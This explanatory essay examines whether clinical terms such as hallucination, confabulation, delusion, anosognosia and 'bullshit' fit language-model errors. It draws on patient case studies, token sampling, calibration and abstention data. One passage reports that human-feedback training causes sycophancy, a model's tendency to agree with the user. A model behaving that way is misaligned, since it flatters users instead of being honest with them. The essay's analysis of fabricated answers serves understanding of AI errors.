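# Clinical terms for AI errors: confabulation, delusion and anosognosia, and what they distort

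## What do the clinical words mean, and how does a language model come to state a falsehood?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on these models. They sometimes give false answers that are fluent, detailed and show no sign of doubt, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Most people call this "hallucination", a psychiatric term. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the neurologist's word for a kind of false memory. Two other clinical terms, "delusion" and "anosognosia", also appear in writing about AI. Doctors use the four terms for different conditions. Whether any of them suits a language model depends on what the term means for a patient and on how the model produces text.

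### The words in the clinic

A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. The American Psychiatric Association defines hallucinations as experiences with the clarity of real perception "but without the external stimulation of the relevant sensory organ", as Altieri and Battaglini report in *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (2026). Mistaking a coat on a door for a man is an illusion instead, because the coat does stimulate the eye. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome as Another Cause of Visual Hallucinations* (Voit, Jerusik and Chu, 2021) describes a woman of 68 who came to an emergency department after four days of visions on her left side. "I see my dog, but I know he is not there," she told the doctors. She also saw her dead mother there, and both disappeared when she looked to the right. Scans showed a stroke in the part of the brain that handles vision. Her visions met the definition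 of hallucinations even though she did not believe the dog was there. Altieri and Battaglini report that up to 60% of people with her condition, Charles Bonnet syndrome, are confused by their visions at first.

Confabulation concerns what people claim, most often about their own past. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, define it as producing false memories with no intent to deceive. In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he sincerely answers "4 months", but he has been married for 30 years. Asked how he came to have four children in four months, he says, also sincerely, that they are adopted, which is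 untrue too.

Clinicians call confabulation "provoked" when it comes in reply to a question. To find patients for their trial, Triviño and colleagues used an interview of 60 questions designed to provoke it. Some of the questions, such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985 or what the made-up word "adikapo" means, should be answered "I don't know". Spontaneous confabulation occurs without a question, and the patient may act on it. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was a patient in his hospital and kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was convinced that she worked at the hospital and had to see patients.

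The definition of confabulation is disputed. Most clinical definitions require that the claim be false and that the speaker not wish to deceive. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, objects to requiring falsity, because a patient with no access to his own past may give his correct age by luck, and the answer is no better founded for being right. The philosopher William Hirstein avoids this problem by leaving falsity out. On his account, a person confabulates if she makes a claim that she confidently believes, but the thought is ill-grounded and she does not know this, though she should. Bernecker rejects that account too, because a genuine memory can lose its grounds. Suppose Jill learned that Kennedy died in 1963, and friends later trick her with convincing evidence for 1964. She may still remember the right year, although she no longer has adequate reason to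 believe it.

Bernecker's own criterion for confabulation is causal. A memory depends on an earlier mental state, meaning that the person would not have the memory now without that state, and a confabulation lacks the proper dependence. Some writers also use "confabulation" outside the clinic, for the ill-founded explanations that healthy people give of their own choices.

*Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) quotes the definition of delusion in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In outline, a delusion is a false belief about the outside world that rests on faulty inference and that the person keeps despite plain proof against it and disagreement from nearly everyone else. The definition excludes articles of religious faith. *I was trying to save the world* (2025), a study of Buddhist meditators in the West,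 quotes a shorter wording from the manual that, without mentioning falsity, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs" that conflicting evidence does not change.

Zigic and Aljukic (2025), in *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, describe an 84-year-old man who accused his wife of being somebody else. He demanded to see her identity card, and when she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. He had Capgras syndrome, the belief that a double has replaced someone close. The man denied having hallucinations. According to *Beyond the Imposter* (2025), such patients recognise the person's looks and behaviour but still believe the person is an impostor, so the error is not in their perception.

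Delusion and confabulation are harder to tell apart. Bernecker's distinction is that a delusion must withstand counterevidence, while a confabulation need not. In practice, many confabulations also withstand it. Triviño and colleagues describe patients who felt strongly that they were right and resisted any confrontation with the truth.

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", to describe two patients who seemed not to know that a stroke had paralysed their left side. One of them said "It is not as if I am paralyzed", as Langer and Bogousslavsky recount in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (2025). *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (2020) describes a more recent patient, who complained of nothing and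 could not understand why no one helped him get up and walk. When the doctor asked whether he could move his left hand, he grabbed it with his right and shook it vigorously.

Anosognosia requires both a real deficit and a failure to recognise it. The failure can be selective. Langer and Bogousslavsky note that some patients who deny their paralysis will talk readily about their back pain or a hernia, and that showing them that the arm does not move often fails to persuade them. The article *Anosognosia* (2023) in the medical reference work StatPearls distinguishes the condition from psychological denial, in which a person may admit the deficit but play down its consequences. Neurologists call it anosodiaphoria when patients know of the deficit but show no concern about it.

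Several of these terms can apply to the same patient. Someone who does not realise that her arm is paralysed may say it isn't moving because of a sprain. Bernecker lists both anosognosia and Capgras syndrome among the conditions that give rise to confabulation.

### How a model arrives at a wrong date

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2025, the researchers asked it for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist whose birthday appears in few texts. They told it to reply only if it knew, and to give just the day and month. On three separate attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

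A model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts the average English token at about three-quarters of a word. The network uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Because of sampling, the same question can produce three different dates.

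The probabilities come from the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm gradually changes the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a text from the training data and p̂(x) is the probability that the model assigns to it. A text adds almost nothing to this average when its probability is near 1, and adds more as its probability falls.

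Training adjusts the model's weights in whatever ways make the training text more predictable. Nothing in the procedure marks statements as true or false, and the weights do not contain a list of facts with a blank where one is missing.

Suppose the training text never mentioned Kalai's birthday. If the reply has to be a date, and nothing favours one day over another, the best prediction gives each day a probability of 1/365. Sampling still returns a single date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365. There are several competing explanations for why models fabricate some facts more often than others, and why later training does not remove the problem.

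Apart from its weights, a model can draw only on the text it is given, known as the context. This includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents the user has pasted in, and the results of any web search. The context window is the maximum amount of such text that a model can process at once. If the request had contained a short biography of Kalai with his date of birth, the model could have copied the date even if its weights held no trace of it.

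Researchers therefore distinguish errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the training data or the world. The wrong birthday is an error of the second kind. Kalai and colleagues found an example of the first kind when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt and has one D. Part of the difficulty may be that the network receives the word as tokens, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters.

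After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, typically with human feedback. People judge sample replies, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of replies they prefer more likely. Sharpton and colleagues say this stage makes models helpful and able to follow instructions, but also causes sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The training reduces some falsehoods, including common misconceptions, but as the birthday example shows, it does not guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it lacks the information.

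Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, shows how much abstention matters by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

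Compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers but nearly three times as many wrong ones. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%.

To abstain at the right moments, a system needs some usable measure of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with weather forecasts. At a minimum, the average forecast chance of rain should equal the share of days on which it rains. A forecaster can meet this requirement without being useful, by saying "30%" every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days. A stricter requirement, which they take from the statistician Philip Dawid, applies to each forecast figure separately. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

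Models often do well by such standards after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, showing that its confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (the stage that trains on feedback) and matched it less well afterwards.

A well-calibrated model can still give a wrong birthday. If a birthday was not in its training data, a model that assigns 1/365 to every date is perfectly calibrated. But the user sees only "03-07", not the probability, and that answer looks the same as a date backed by strong evidence. To avoid the error, the model also has to abstain when the probability is low, which it did not do in Kalai's case.

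### Four descriptions of one answer

Calling "03-07" a hallucination implies that the model perceived a date that wasn't there. Calling it a confabulation implies that the model had a gap in its memory and filled it, in good faith, with a plausible date. "Delusion" implies that the model believes Kalai was born on 3 July and would still believe it with his birth certificate in the prompt. "Anosognosia" implies that the problem is the missing knowledge behind the date, which the model failed to notice, so the words "if you know" made no difference.

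Each of these descriptions assumes something about what goes on inside the model. The term "fabricated answer" assumes less. It means a fluent, specific and false statement that a model gives as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that chatbots "fabricate specific, confident responses". They had asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered wrongly. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

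In everyday English "fabricate" can suggest lying. Here it means only that the model put the statement together, and it leaves open whether anything in the process resembles perceiving, remembering, believing or failing to notice. One can apply the term by comparing the model's output with the facts. The term excludes answers that happen to be right, which is rather arbitrary. A model that picks days at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and that answer does not count as fabricated, although the model produced it in exactly the same way as the wrong ones. By contrast, Hirstein and Bernecker would both count a patient's lucky guess about his age as a confabulation.

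## How did these words reach AI, and how can one tell whether a borrowed word explains anything?

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for something they wanted. A survey by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, quoted in *Hallucination vs Confabulation*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, traces the word to the computer vision researchers Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade. Around 2000, Baker and Kanade wrote a program that enlarged pictures of faces only a few pixels wide, such as those in surveillance pictures, and added detail based on the general pattern of human faces. "Hallucinated" was a fair word for this detail because the camera had never recorded it, but adding it was the program's purpose. Ji and colleagues mention other welcome uses in computer vision, such as filling in a missing part of an image.

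Text-generation researchers gave "hallucination" its negative sense. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) cites a 2020 study of automatic summaries by Joshua Maynez and colleagues. A program that summarises a news report may add a name or number that is not in the report, and researchers called this hallucination. The comparison with clinical hallucination is loose but understandable, because the report is the program's input, roughly as light is the eye's, and nothing in the report corresponds to the added name or number.

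When people applied the word to chatbots, even this much of the comparison often failed. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022, defined hallucination in its GPT-4 technical report as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". But many chatbot errors involve no source. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday, it answered "03-07", though the prompt contained no date it could have misreported. As Pantsar and Fabry point out, OpenAI conceded in a footnote to the report that the word may make the model seem human and mislead people about how it learns, but kept using it.

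Newspapers brought the AI sense of "hallucinate" to the general public in 2023. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, repeats the story that this sense came from a New York Times piece by Kevin Roose of 16 February 2023, but it began about three years earlier.

Pantsar and Fabry offer several reasons why "hallucination" caught on. People readily treat machines as persons. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum had trouble convincing some users of ELIZA, his very simple chatbot, that it was not human. New fields also tend to borrow their vocabulary, a habit that Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre call conceptual borrowing. AI researchers took "neuron" from brain science, and neuroscientists took "circuit" and "coding" in return. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive as well, since "hallucination" sounds better than "mistake" in a competitive market,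 but that would not explain why academic researchers had used the word before there was much of a chatbot market.

### The case for "confabulation"

Objections to "hallucination" came within months of ChatGPT's release. Beren (2023), in *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*, called his objection a "minor terminological nitpick". He wrote that psychology already had the right word, "confabulation", for what amnesic patients do when they are asked about an event and invent a plausible story instead of admitting that they don't know. In April 2023 the journalist Benj Edwards proposed the same word in Ars Technica, arguing that both patients and chatbots fill gaps creatively. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) added that none of these errors comes from misperceiving the user's prompt. AuntMinnie reported that letters in a medical journal that summer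 also took up the question, partly because some doctors find "hallucination" stigmatising.

The objection to "hallucination" is sound, at least for text. A hallucination is a perception, and a language model that processes only text does not see or hear anything. That doesn't make "confabulation" the right word, and the case for it is much weaker.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, give the fullest medical version of that case. They say "hallucination" is familiar and conveys that the model creates something, but implies sensation and consciousness. They consider "confabulation" less familiar and less vivid, but think it describes how a model generates text from patterns and context, without implying consciousness. It is doubtful that the word avoids this implication. On Hirstein's account, a confabulator confidently believes what she says. Smith and colleagues'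 own definition, a false memory produced with no intent to deceive, also seems to presuppose someone who has memories and could have lied about them.

Smith and colleagues observe that a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, and suggest that this randomness probably explains the false details. But randomness only explains why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, not why all three were wrong. If the software had always picked the most likely token, the model would have given the same date every time, and with no information about Kalai, that date would almost certainly have been wrong too.

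In the most ambitious part of their article, they compare current language models to a left hemisphere working without the right. Confabulation, they write, often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves the left dominant, and the left alone is literal, focused on detail and too optimistic about its own abilities. In their comparison, a human who checks the model's work serves as the right hemisphere. They suggest that future systems may consist of several specialised models connected somewhat as brain regions are.

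Smith and colleagues call this analogy a map for developing AI, but it is hard to find a conclusion they draw from it that one could not have reached without it. A doctor should check a chatbot's answer because it may be wrong, and that reason doesn't depend on how the brain's hemispheres work. Developers have since built systems in which several models criticise one another's answers, so the forecast was reasonable. But it didn't require neuroanatomy, since offices and newspapers also divide work among specialists and have one person check another's work.

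de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, an article in the journal NPP—Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience, keep both words and assign them to different machines. They use "confabulation" for the errors of text models and "hallucination" for speech recognition, the software that turns recorded speech into writing. Speech recognition has an input signal, and it sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke. OpenAI's system Whisper is more likely to do so when the recording is silent or the speaker articulates poorly. This restores the feature that the word had in work on summaries: one can hold the output against the input and find something extra. De Boer and colleagues stress that Whisper does not hear anything, and that the analogy is "functional rather than experiential".

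They also narrow "confabulation" to exclude mistakes that a model repeats from its training data, because in those cases the model is misinformed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* offers a more technical definition, reserving the word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when one repeats the question.

Vannacci (2026) continues the debate in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal NEJM AI. He argues that "hallucination" wrongly locates the error in perception and that "confabulation" is a better borrowed term. He also distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation in models, with clinical use in mind. This distinction could be useful if the two kinds of error had different causes or if doctors should respond to them differently, but otherwise it only adds another borrowed word.

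### "Bullshit"

Another group of critics wanted to drop psychiatric terms altogether. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had defined "bullshit" as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to lead others away from it. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu applied this definition to chatbots in *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023). They thought "confabulation" better than "hallucination", but faulted both words because in medicine each refers to the result of a malfunction.

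Pantsar and Fabry regard the account of AI bullshit by Hicks and colleagues (2024), three philosophers in Glasgow, as the most developed. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which is not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from its designers, who built it to produce text that seems human. They acknowledge that a rock is trivially indifferent to the truth in the same way, but reply that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like a series of assertions.

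"ChatGPT is bullshit" makes the case for hard bullshit more tentatively than the case for soft bullshit. The argument for hard bullshit relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Treated this way, ChatGPT seems to be trying to pass for an ordinary conversation partner.

The bullshit account has the clear advantage of covering both true and false answers, because the same process generates both. The term "fabricated answer" leaves out guesses that happen to be correct.

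If every output is bullshit, though, nobody can use the word to decide which outputs to trust. "Indifference" also fits some of the evidence badly. GPT-4 was well calibrated before its reinforcement learning, and gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstained on SimpleQA. Hicks and colleagues allow that ChatGPT can track the truth, but only indirectly and incidentally. That claim is harder to defend for a model whose developers deliberately train it to abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

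Hicks and colleagues also argued that people who think a model hallucinates will try to repair its inputs, for instance by connecting it to a search engine or a database, and that such repairs had not worked well. This conclusion has held up poorly. Two years later, De Boer and colleagues listed retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's context, among the methods that tie answers more firmly to their sources.

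### What an analogy can do for a science

All these proposals compare an unfamiliar thing with a more familiar one, and disputes over them tend to be about whether the two are "really" alike. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a better way to frame the question. Her main example compared a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. The features we know they share, such as moving and colliding, make up the positive analogy. Shine and colour belong to the negative analogy, because billiard balls have them and molecules don't. If nobody yet knows whether the two share a feature, it belongs to the neutral analogy.

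According to Hesse, the neutral analogy makes a comparison useful in research because it suggests what to look for next. In 1860 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell treated a gas as a collection of tiny, hard, perfectly elastic balls and worked out how they would behave. He was surprised by one result, which nobody had built into the comparison: the viscosity of a gas, its resistance to flowing, should be the same whether the gas is thin or dense. He and his wife Katherine then measured it, and the prediction held over a wide range of pressures.

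Hesse also set out the opposing view, in a dialogue between imaginary followers of the physicists Pierre Duhem and Norman Campbell. Duhem's follower holds that the billiard balls only help scientists think, and can be discarded once they have the equations. Campbell's follower replies that without the balls, nobody would know how to extend the equations to new cases. People who want to replace "confabulation" with "factually incorrect" are in effect taking Duhem's side.

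She required that the features of the familiar thing be causally connected with one another, and that the unfamiliar thing not be known to lack any feature essential to that connection. The colour of a billiard ball has no effect on how it bounces, so molecules can be compared to billiard balls even though they have no colour, but the comparison would be useless if molecules could not collide.

### Three claims that a clinical word can make

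Someone who says that a model confabulates may be claiming any of three things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

The most modest likeness is one of behaviour, where the model's answers look like the patient's. This is often easy to show. Henry's story of the adopted children and ChatGPT's reading of PGGB are both specific, fluent and free of visible doubt. But a student who bluffs in an oral exam gives similar answers, as do people who give directions in a town they do not know. Because many different causes can produce this behaviour, the likeness alone is weak evidence for any one of them.

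A stronger claim is that the errors have a similar cause, meaning that whatever goes wrong in the patient also goes wrong, in some recognisable form, in the model. Supporting this requires a reasonably good theory of the patient's condition and evidence about what happens inside the model, preferably from experiments that change the suspected cause to see whether the errors change too. The similarity must also be specific, because a cause as broad as "filling in what is missing" would also apply to Baker and Kanade's face program.

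The most demanding claim is that one can predict a new fact about models from findings on patients, as Maxwell's billiard balls led to a new fact about gases. The prediction must come from the clinic and be definite enough to fail. It must also go beyond what one would expect from the plain statistical account, which covers the network's token prediction, the text it has processed and the answers its training rewarded. Otherwise almost any clinical word would succeed, since some finding on patients usually resembles something already known about models.

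De Boer and colleagues' comparison between Whisper and people who hear voices shows how one of these claims can be true without another. The behaviour is alike in several respects. Whisper sometimes repeats words endlessly, and the voices patients hear are repetitive too. Explicit harm, such as violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, appears in 38% of Whisper's invented passages, and the voices are often abusive or threatening. Whisper occasionally switches to another language even though the user has specified English, and bilingual patients may hear voices in either of their languages.

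De Boer and colleagues state that the causal mechanisms "differ fundamentally". In patients, one theory is that the brain fails to mark its own inner speech as its own. Whisper has no inner speech to mislabel. It computes which text is likely, given the sound, and the threats and stereotypes come from regularities in its training data. Yet they also write of shared computational principles, because brain and software can both be described as drawing inferences under uncertainty, and both go wrong when expectation outweighs evidence. That may well be true, but a weather forecast is also an inference under uncertainty, so the similarity is too general to predict specific errors from.

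The findings on hearing loss come closest to a prediction. The odds that a person has auditory hallucinations rise by a factor of 1.02 for each decibel of hearing loss in the better ear, so they are about 2.2 times as high (1.02⁴⁰) with 40 decibels more loss. By analogy, Whisper should invent more words as the recording gets worse, and it does. But we could also predict this from how Whisper works, because when the sound carries little information, the patterns from training decide the output. The comparison would add something only if the match were more detailed, such as the same rise per decibel, and it gives no reason to expect that.

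De Boer and colleagues also liken a model's temperature setting to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They call the likeness functional, list many differences, and do not offer it as a prediction. But because drugs that block dopamine can reduce auditory hallucinations, a reader might expect a lower temperature to reduce fabricated answers. It would when the correct token is the most likely one, because the model would choose fewer unlikely tokens. When the model has no information, as with Kalai's birthday, a lower temperature would just make it repeat one wrong date. The account of sampling explains both results, while the comparison with dopamine suggests only the first.

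### Do all the metaphors fail?

Pantsar and Fabry would reject all three words well before any such tests. They argue that the words fail even as metaphors and make chatbot mistakes harder to understand. Their argument starts from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor maps features of a source domain, which people understand fairly well, onto a target domain, which they want to understand. "I'm a little rusty today," for example, maps a feature of machines onto the mind. A metaphor needs such a mapping, though it may be incomplete and untidy.

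Pantsar and Fabry list three ways a metaphor can fail, though they do not claim the list is complete. The two domains may be too dissimilar, as in "Snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that a snake can kill. There may be no known workable mapping between them, as in their example "Mathematics is poetry". Or the source may be unclear, as in "life is hell", since religions disagree about hell and most people know more about life than about hell. They find the following faults in the words for chatbot mistakes.

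| Word | Too little similarity | No workable mapping | Unclear source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Chatbots have no conscious perception | Hallucinating belongs to perception, answering to the production of language | Disciplines and cultures differ on what hallucinations are |
| Confabulation | Chatbots have no personal past to remember, and do not talk to make sense of their own lives | – | Researchers use several competing concepts |
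| Bullshit | Chatbots do not engage in activities and have no agenda | – | – |

They add that Hicks and colleagues change the subject when they discuss hard bullshit. Hard bullshit requires ChatGPT to really have intentions, although a user may describe it as if it had them. If the relevant intentions are the developers', the term no longer describes the chatbot.

The 2024 preprint argues against "confabulation", but the abstract of the version that Pantsar and Fabry later published in the philosophy journal Synthese names only hallucinating and bullshitting as metaphors to criticize. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* similarly criticizes all three terms, on the grounds that "hallucination" presupposes perception, while "confabulation" and "bullshit" presuppose an agent with some attitude to the truth.

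Pantsar and Fabry argue that this is more than a matter of language, because some users will not recognise the words as metaphors and may come to believe that a chatbot perceives, intends or feels. They also reject the defence that the words have only their everyday meaning, since people disagree about everyday psychological words too. They end by asking what a metaphor provides that "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect" does not.

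The challenge is fair, but the argument leading up to it proves less than they think. Much of it is a list of differences between people and chatbots. Such differences belong to what Hesse calls the negative analogy, and a comparison can be useful despite them. Billiard balls are very different from molecules, yet they are a useful model of how molecules move in a gas. Even comparing snakes with worms can help someone who wants to know how an animal moves without legs. Whether a difference matters depends on what one wants to infer, and on whether the missing feature helps to cause the thing in question.

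De Boer and colleagues suggest this functional reply when they call an analogy functional rather than experiential. A functional analogy compares what the parts of two systems do. It need not assume that both systems are conscious, just as comparing the heart to a pump does not assume that the pump is alive. For speech recognition, the reply also removes the second fault in the table, because the recording can stand for the stimulus and the transcript for what the patient reports hearing.

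"Confabulation" is the harder case. Pantsar and Fabry argue that its defenders face a problem whether they use the word broadly or narrowly. The broad sense covers so many conditions that it is unclear what one is borrowing. Pantsar and Fabry accept that narrowing it to false memories of events in one's own life would remove the vagueness, but the word would then require episodic memory, the ability to recall such events, which chatbots lack.

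A definition between the two is possible, though, and it need not require consciousness or a personal past. Triviño and colleagues asked their patients for the meaning of the made-up word "adikapo", and a patient who invents one is not recalling an episode of his life. One could also adapt Bernecker's causal criterion to require that a model's answer depend on the relevant facts in its training text or context, rather than on an earlier mental state. DeepSeek-V3 would presumably have given the same three dates if Kalai had been born on another day, so its answers lacked that dependence. A lucky correct guess would count as a confabulation on this definition, as it does for Bernecker. A popular misconception that the model had absorbed from its training text would not, which agrees with de Boer and colleagues' remark about misinformed models.

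So the functional reply succeeds against the charge that models cannot confabulate. But it provides only a definition, which sorts errors without explaining them. Saying that an answer did not depend on the facts identifies what was missing, but doesn't explain what produced the answer or why nothing stopped it.

To tell whether a borrowed clinical word explains an AI error, one needs a theory of the clinical condition, and here some of the differences between people and models that Pantsar and Fabry list may matter a great deal. De Boer and colleagues describe a theory in which the mind checks what memory retrieves against earlier memories and the task at hand. Confabulations are the responses that get through when this check is faulty. If this theory is correct, one can ask whether a model has a comparable check, and its lack of a personal past may not weaken the comparison. Pantsar and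 Fabry, by contrast, point to an emerging consensus that people confabulate largely to make sense of themselves and their experiences. If that need produces the false stories, models lack the feature on which the comparison depends.

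## Why do patients confabulate?

Confabulation usually follows brain damage, and doctors can often tell what caused the damage. The classic cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, most often in heavy drinkers. Head injuries, brain inflammation and lack of oxygen can also lead to confabulation. Another common cause is a burst aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, a vessel that supplies the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes. Henry, the man who believed he had been married for four months, had such an aneurysm. Moscovitch's *Confabulation* (1995) prints the interview with him under the initials HW and reports widespread damage to both frontal lobes after surgeons clipped the aneurysm.

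Dementia is another cause. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a 77-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease. When she saw pictures of foreign cities, she would talk about journeys there that she had never made. When her doctors asked why she had no photographs of these journeys, she gave a plausible explanation.

Confabulation can follow damage to any of more than 20 brain areas, according to Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. This variety is one reason researchers disagree about whether confabulation is a single disorder.

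### Four forms

The Swiss neurologist Armin Schnider distinguishes four forms of confabulation. The mildest is the intrusion, in which a patient recalling a list of words in a memory test adds words that were not on it. Healthy people add about one.

A momentary confabulation is a false answer or remark in conversation, such as Henry's "4 months". A fantastic confabulation conflicts with any ordinary idea of what can happen. For example, a 34-year-old man whose brain had been deprived of oxygen when his heart stopped told hospital staff that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy.

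In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on their false beliefs and are disoriented, for instance about the date or where they are. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, describe a 58-year-old woman who walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room. She left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although they were all adults. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed.

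The older division into provoked and spontaneous confabulation does not fully match these forms. Some researchers call intrusions "provoked" because the examiner asked the patient to recall the list. Others use the word for momentary confabulations because somebody asked a question. "Spontaneous" is also hard to apply, since examiners can never be sure that they didn't prompt a story. Schnider and colleagues therefore counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they acted on their stories.

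In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues examined how often the four forms occur together in 29 patients with severe memory loss after a first brain injury. They counted wrong words in a list-learning test and false answers to a questionnaire about the patient's life, general knowledge, and the time and place. They also noted which patients acted on false beliefs. Five of the patients show how differently the forms can combine.

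| Patient | Wrong words in list test | False answers to questionnaire | Acts on false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 57, Korsakoff's syndrome | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| Man of 49, Korsakoff's syndrome | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Man of 52, Korsakoff's syndrome | 5 | 7 | No |
| Man of 19, head injury | 7 | 1 | No |
| Man of 34, lack of oxygen (the "spy") | 1 | 21 | Unclear |

Healthy people may give up to four wrong words, called intrusions, in the list test, but they normally give no false answers to the questionnaire. Intrusions did not reliably correlate with any other form of confabulation. Their correlation with false answers was only 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

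Momentary and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation overlap more. Patients who acted on their beliefs averaged 10 false answers, and the others averaged 5. But much of that difference came from questions about the time and place, which disoriented patients are expected to get wrong. Without those questions, the averages were 4.3 and 1.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

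### Do patients fill gaps in their memory?

The oldest theory, and the one most writers on AI assume, is that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described confabulations of embarrassment, in which patients invent something to hide a lapse of memory. The edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual that Bernecker quotes still linked confabulation with filling such gaps. Benj Edwards and Beren had this idea in mind when they proposed applying the word to chatbots. Bonhoeffer's contemporary Arnold Pick thought that the mind might fill the gaps automatically rather than deliberately, much as it fills in the eye's blind spot.

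If patients have a general tendency to fill gaps, they should also fill gaps that an experimenter creates. Schnider and colleagues wrote 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?", and mixed them with 15 ordinary ones. Nobody can have a memory of Princess Lolita, so any answer other than "I don't know" fills a gap.

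Of the 15 patients who took this test, nine answered none of the fake questions. Only three answered more of them than any healthy person did. The number of fake questions a patient answered also correlated only weakly with the number of intrusions (0.16).

Questions about real life give a similar result. The questionnaire that Nahum and colleagues used includes questions whose right answer is "I don't know", like Triviño and colleagues' question about 13 March 1985. All 19 patients who took it confabulated somewhere in it, but they did so too rarely on these questions for the researchers to analyse those answers separately. The woman with the imaginary journeys took a longer test with 30 such questions. She answered all 30 correctly by admitting that she didn't know, but confabulated on five questions that did have answers.

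Moscovitch had noticed the same pattern in his patients. He writes that confabulating patients' most common error is to give no answer. One of his patients could say where well-known Toronto landmarks were and admitted when he did not know a place, but he confabulated about places he recognised and did not know well. Henry insisted that he could not repair a typewriter or a camera, despite strong suggestions that he could.

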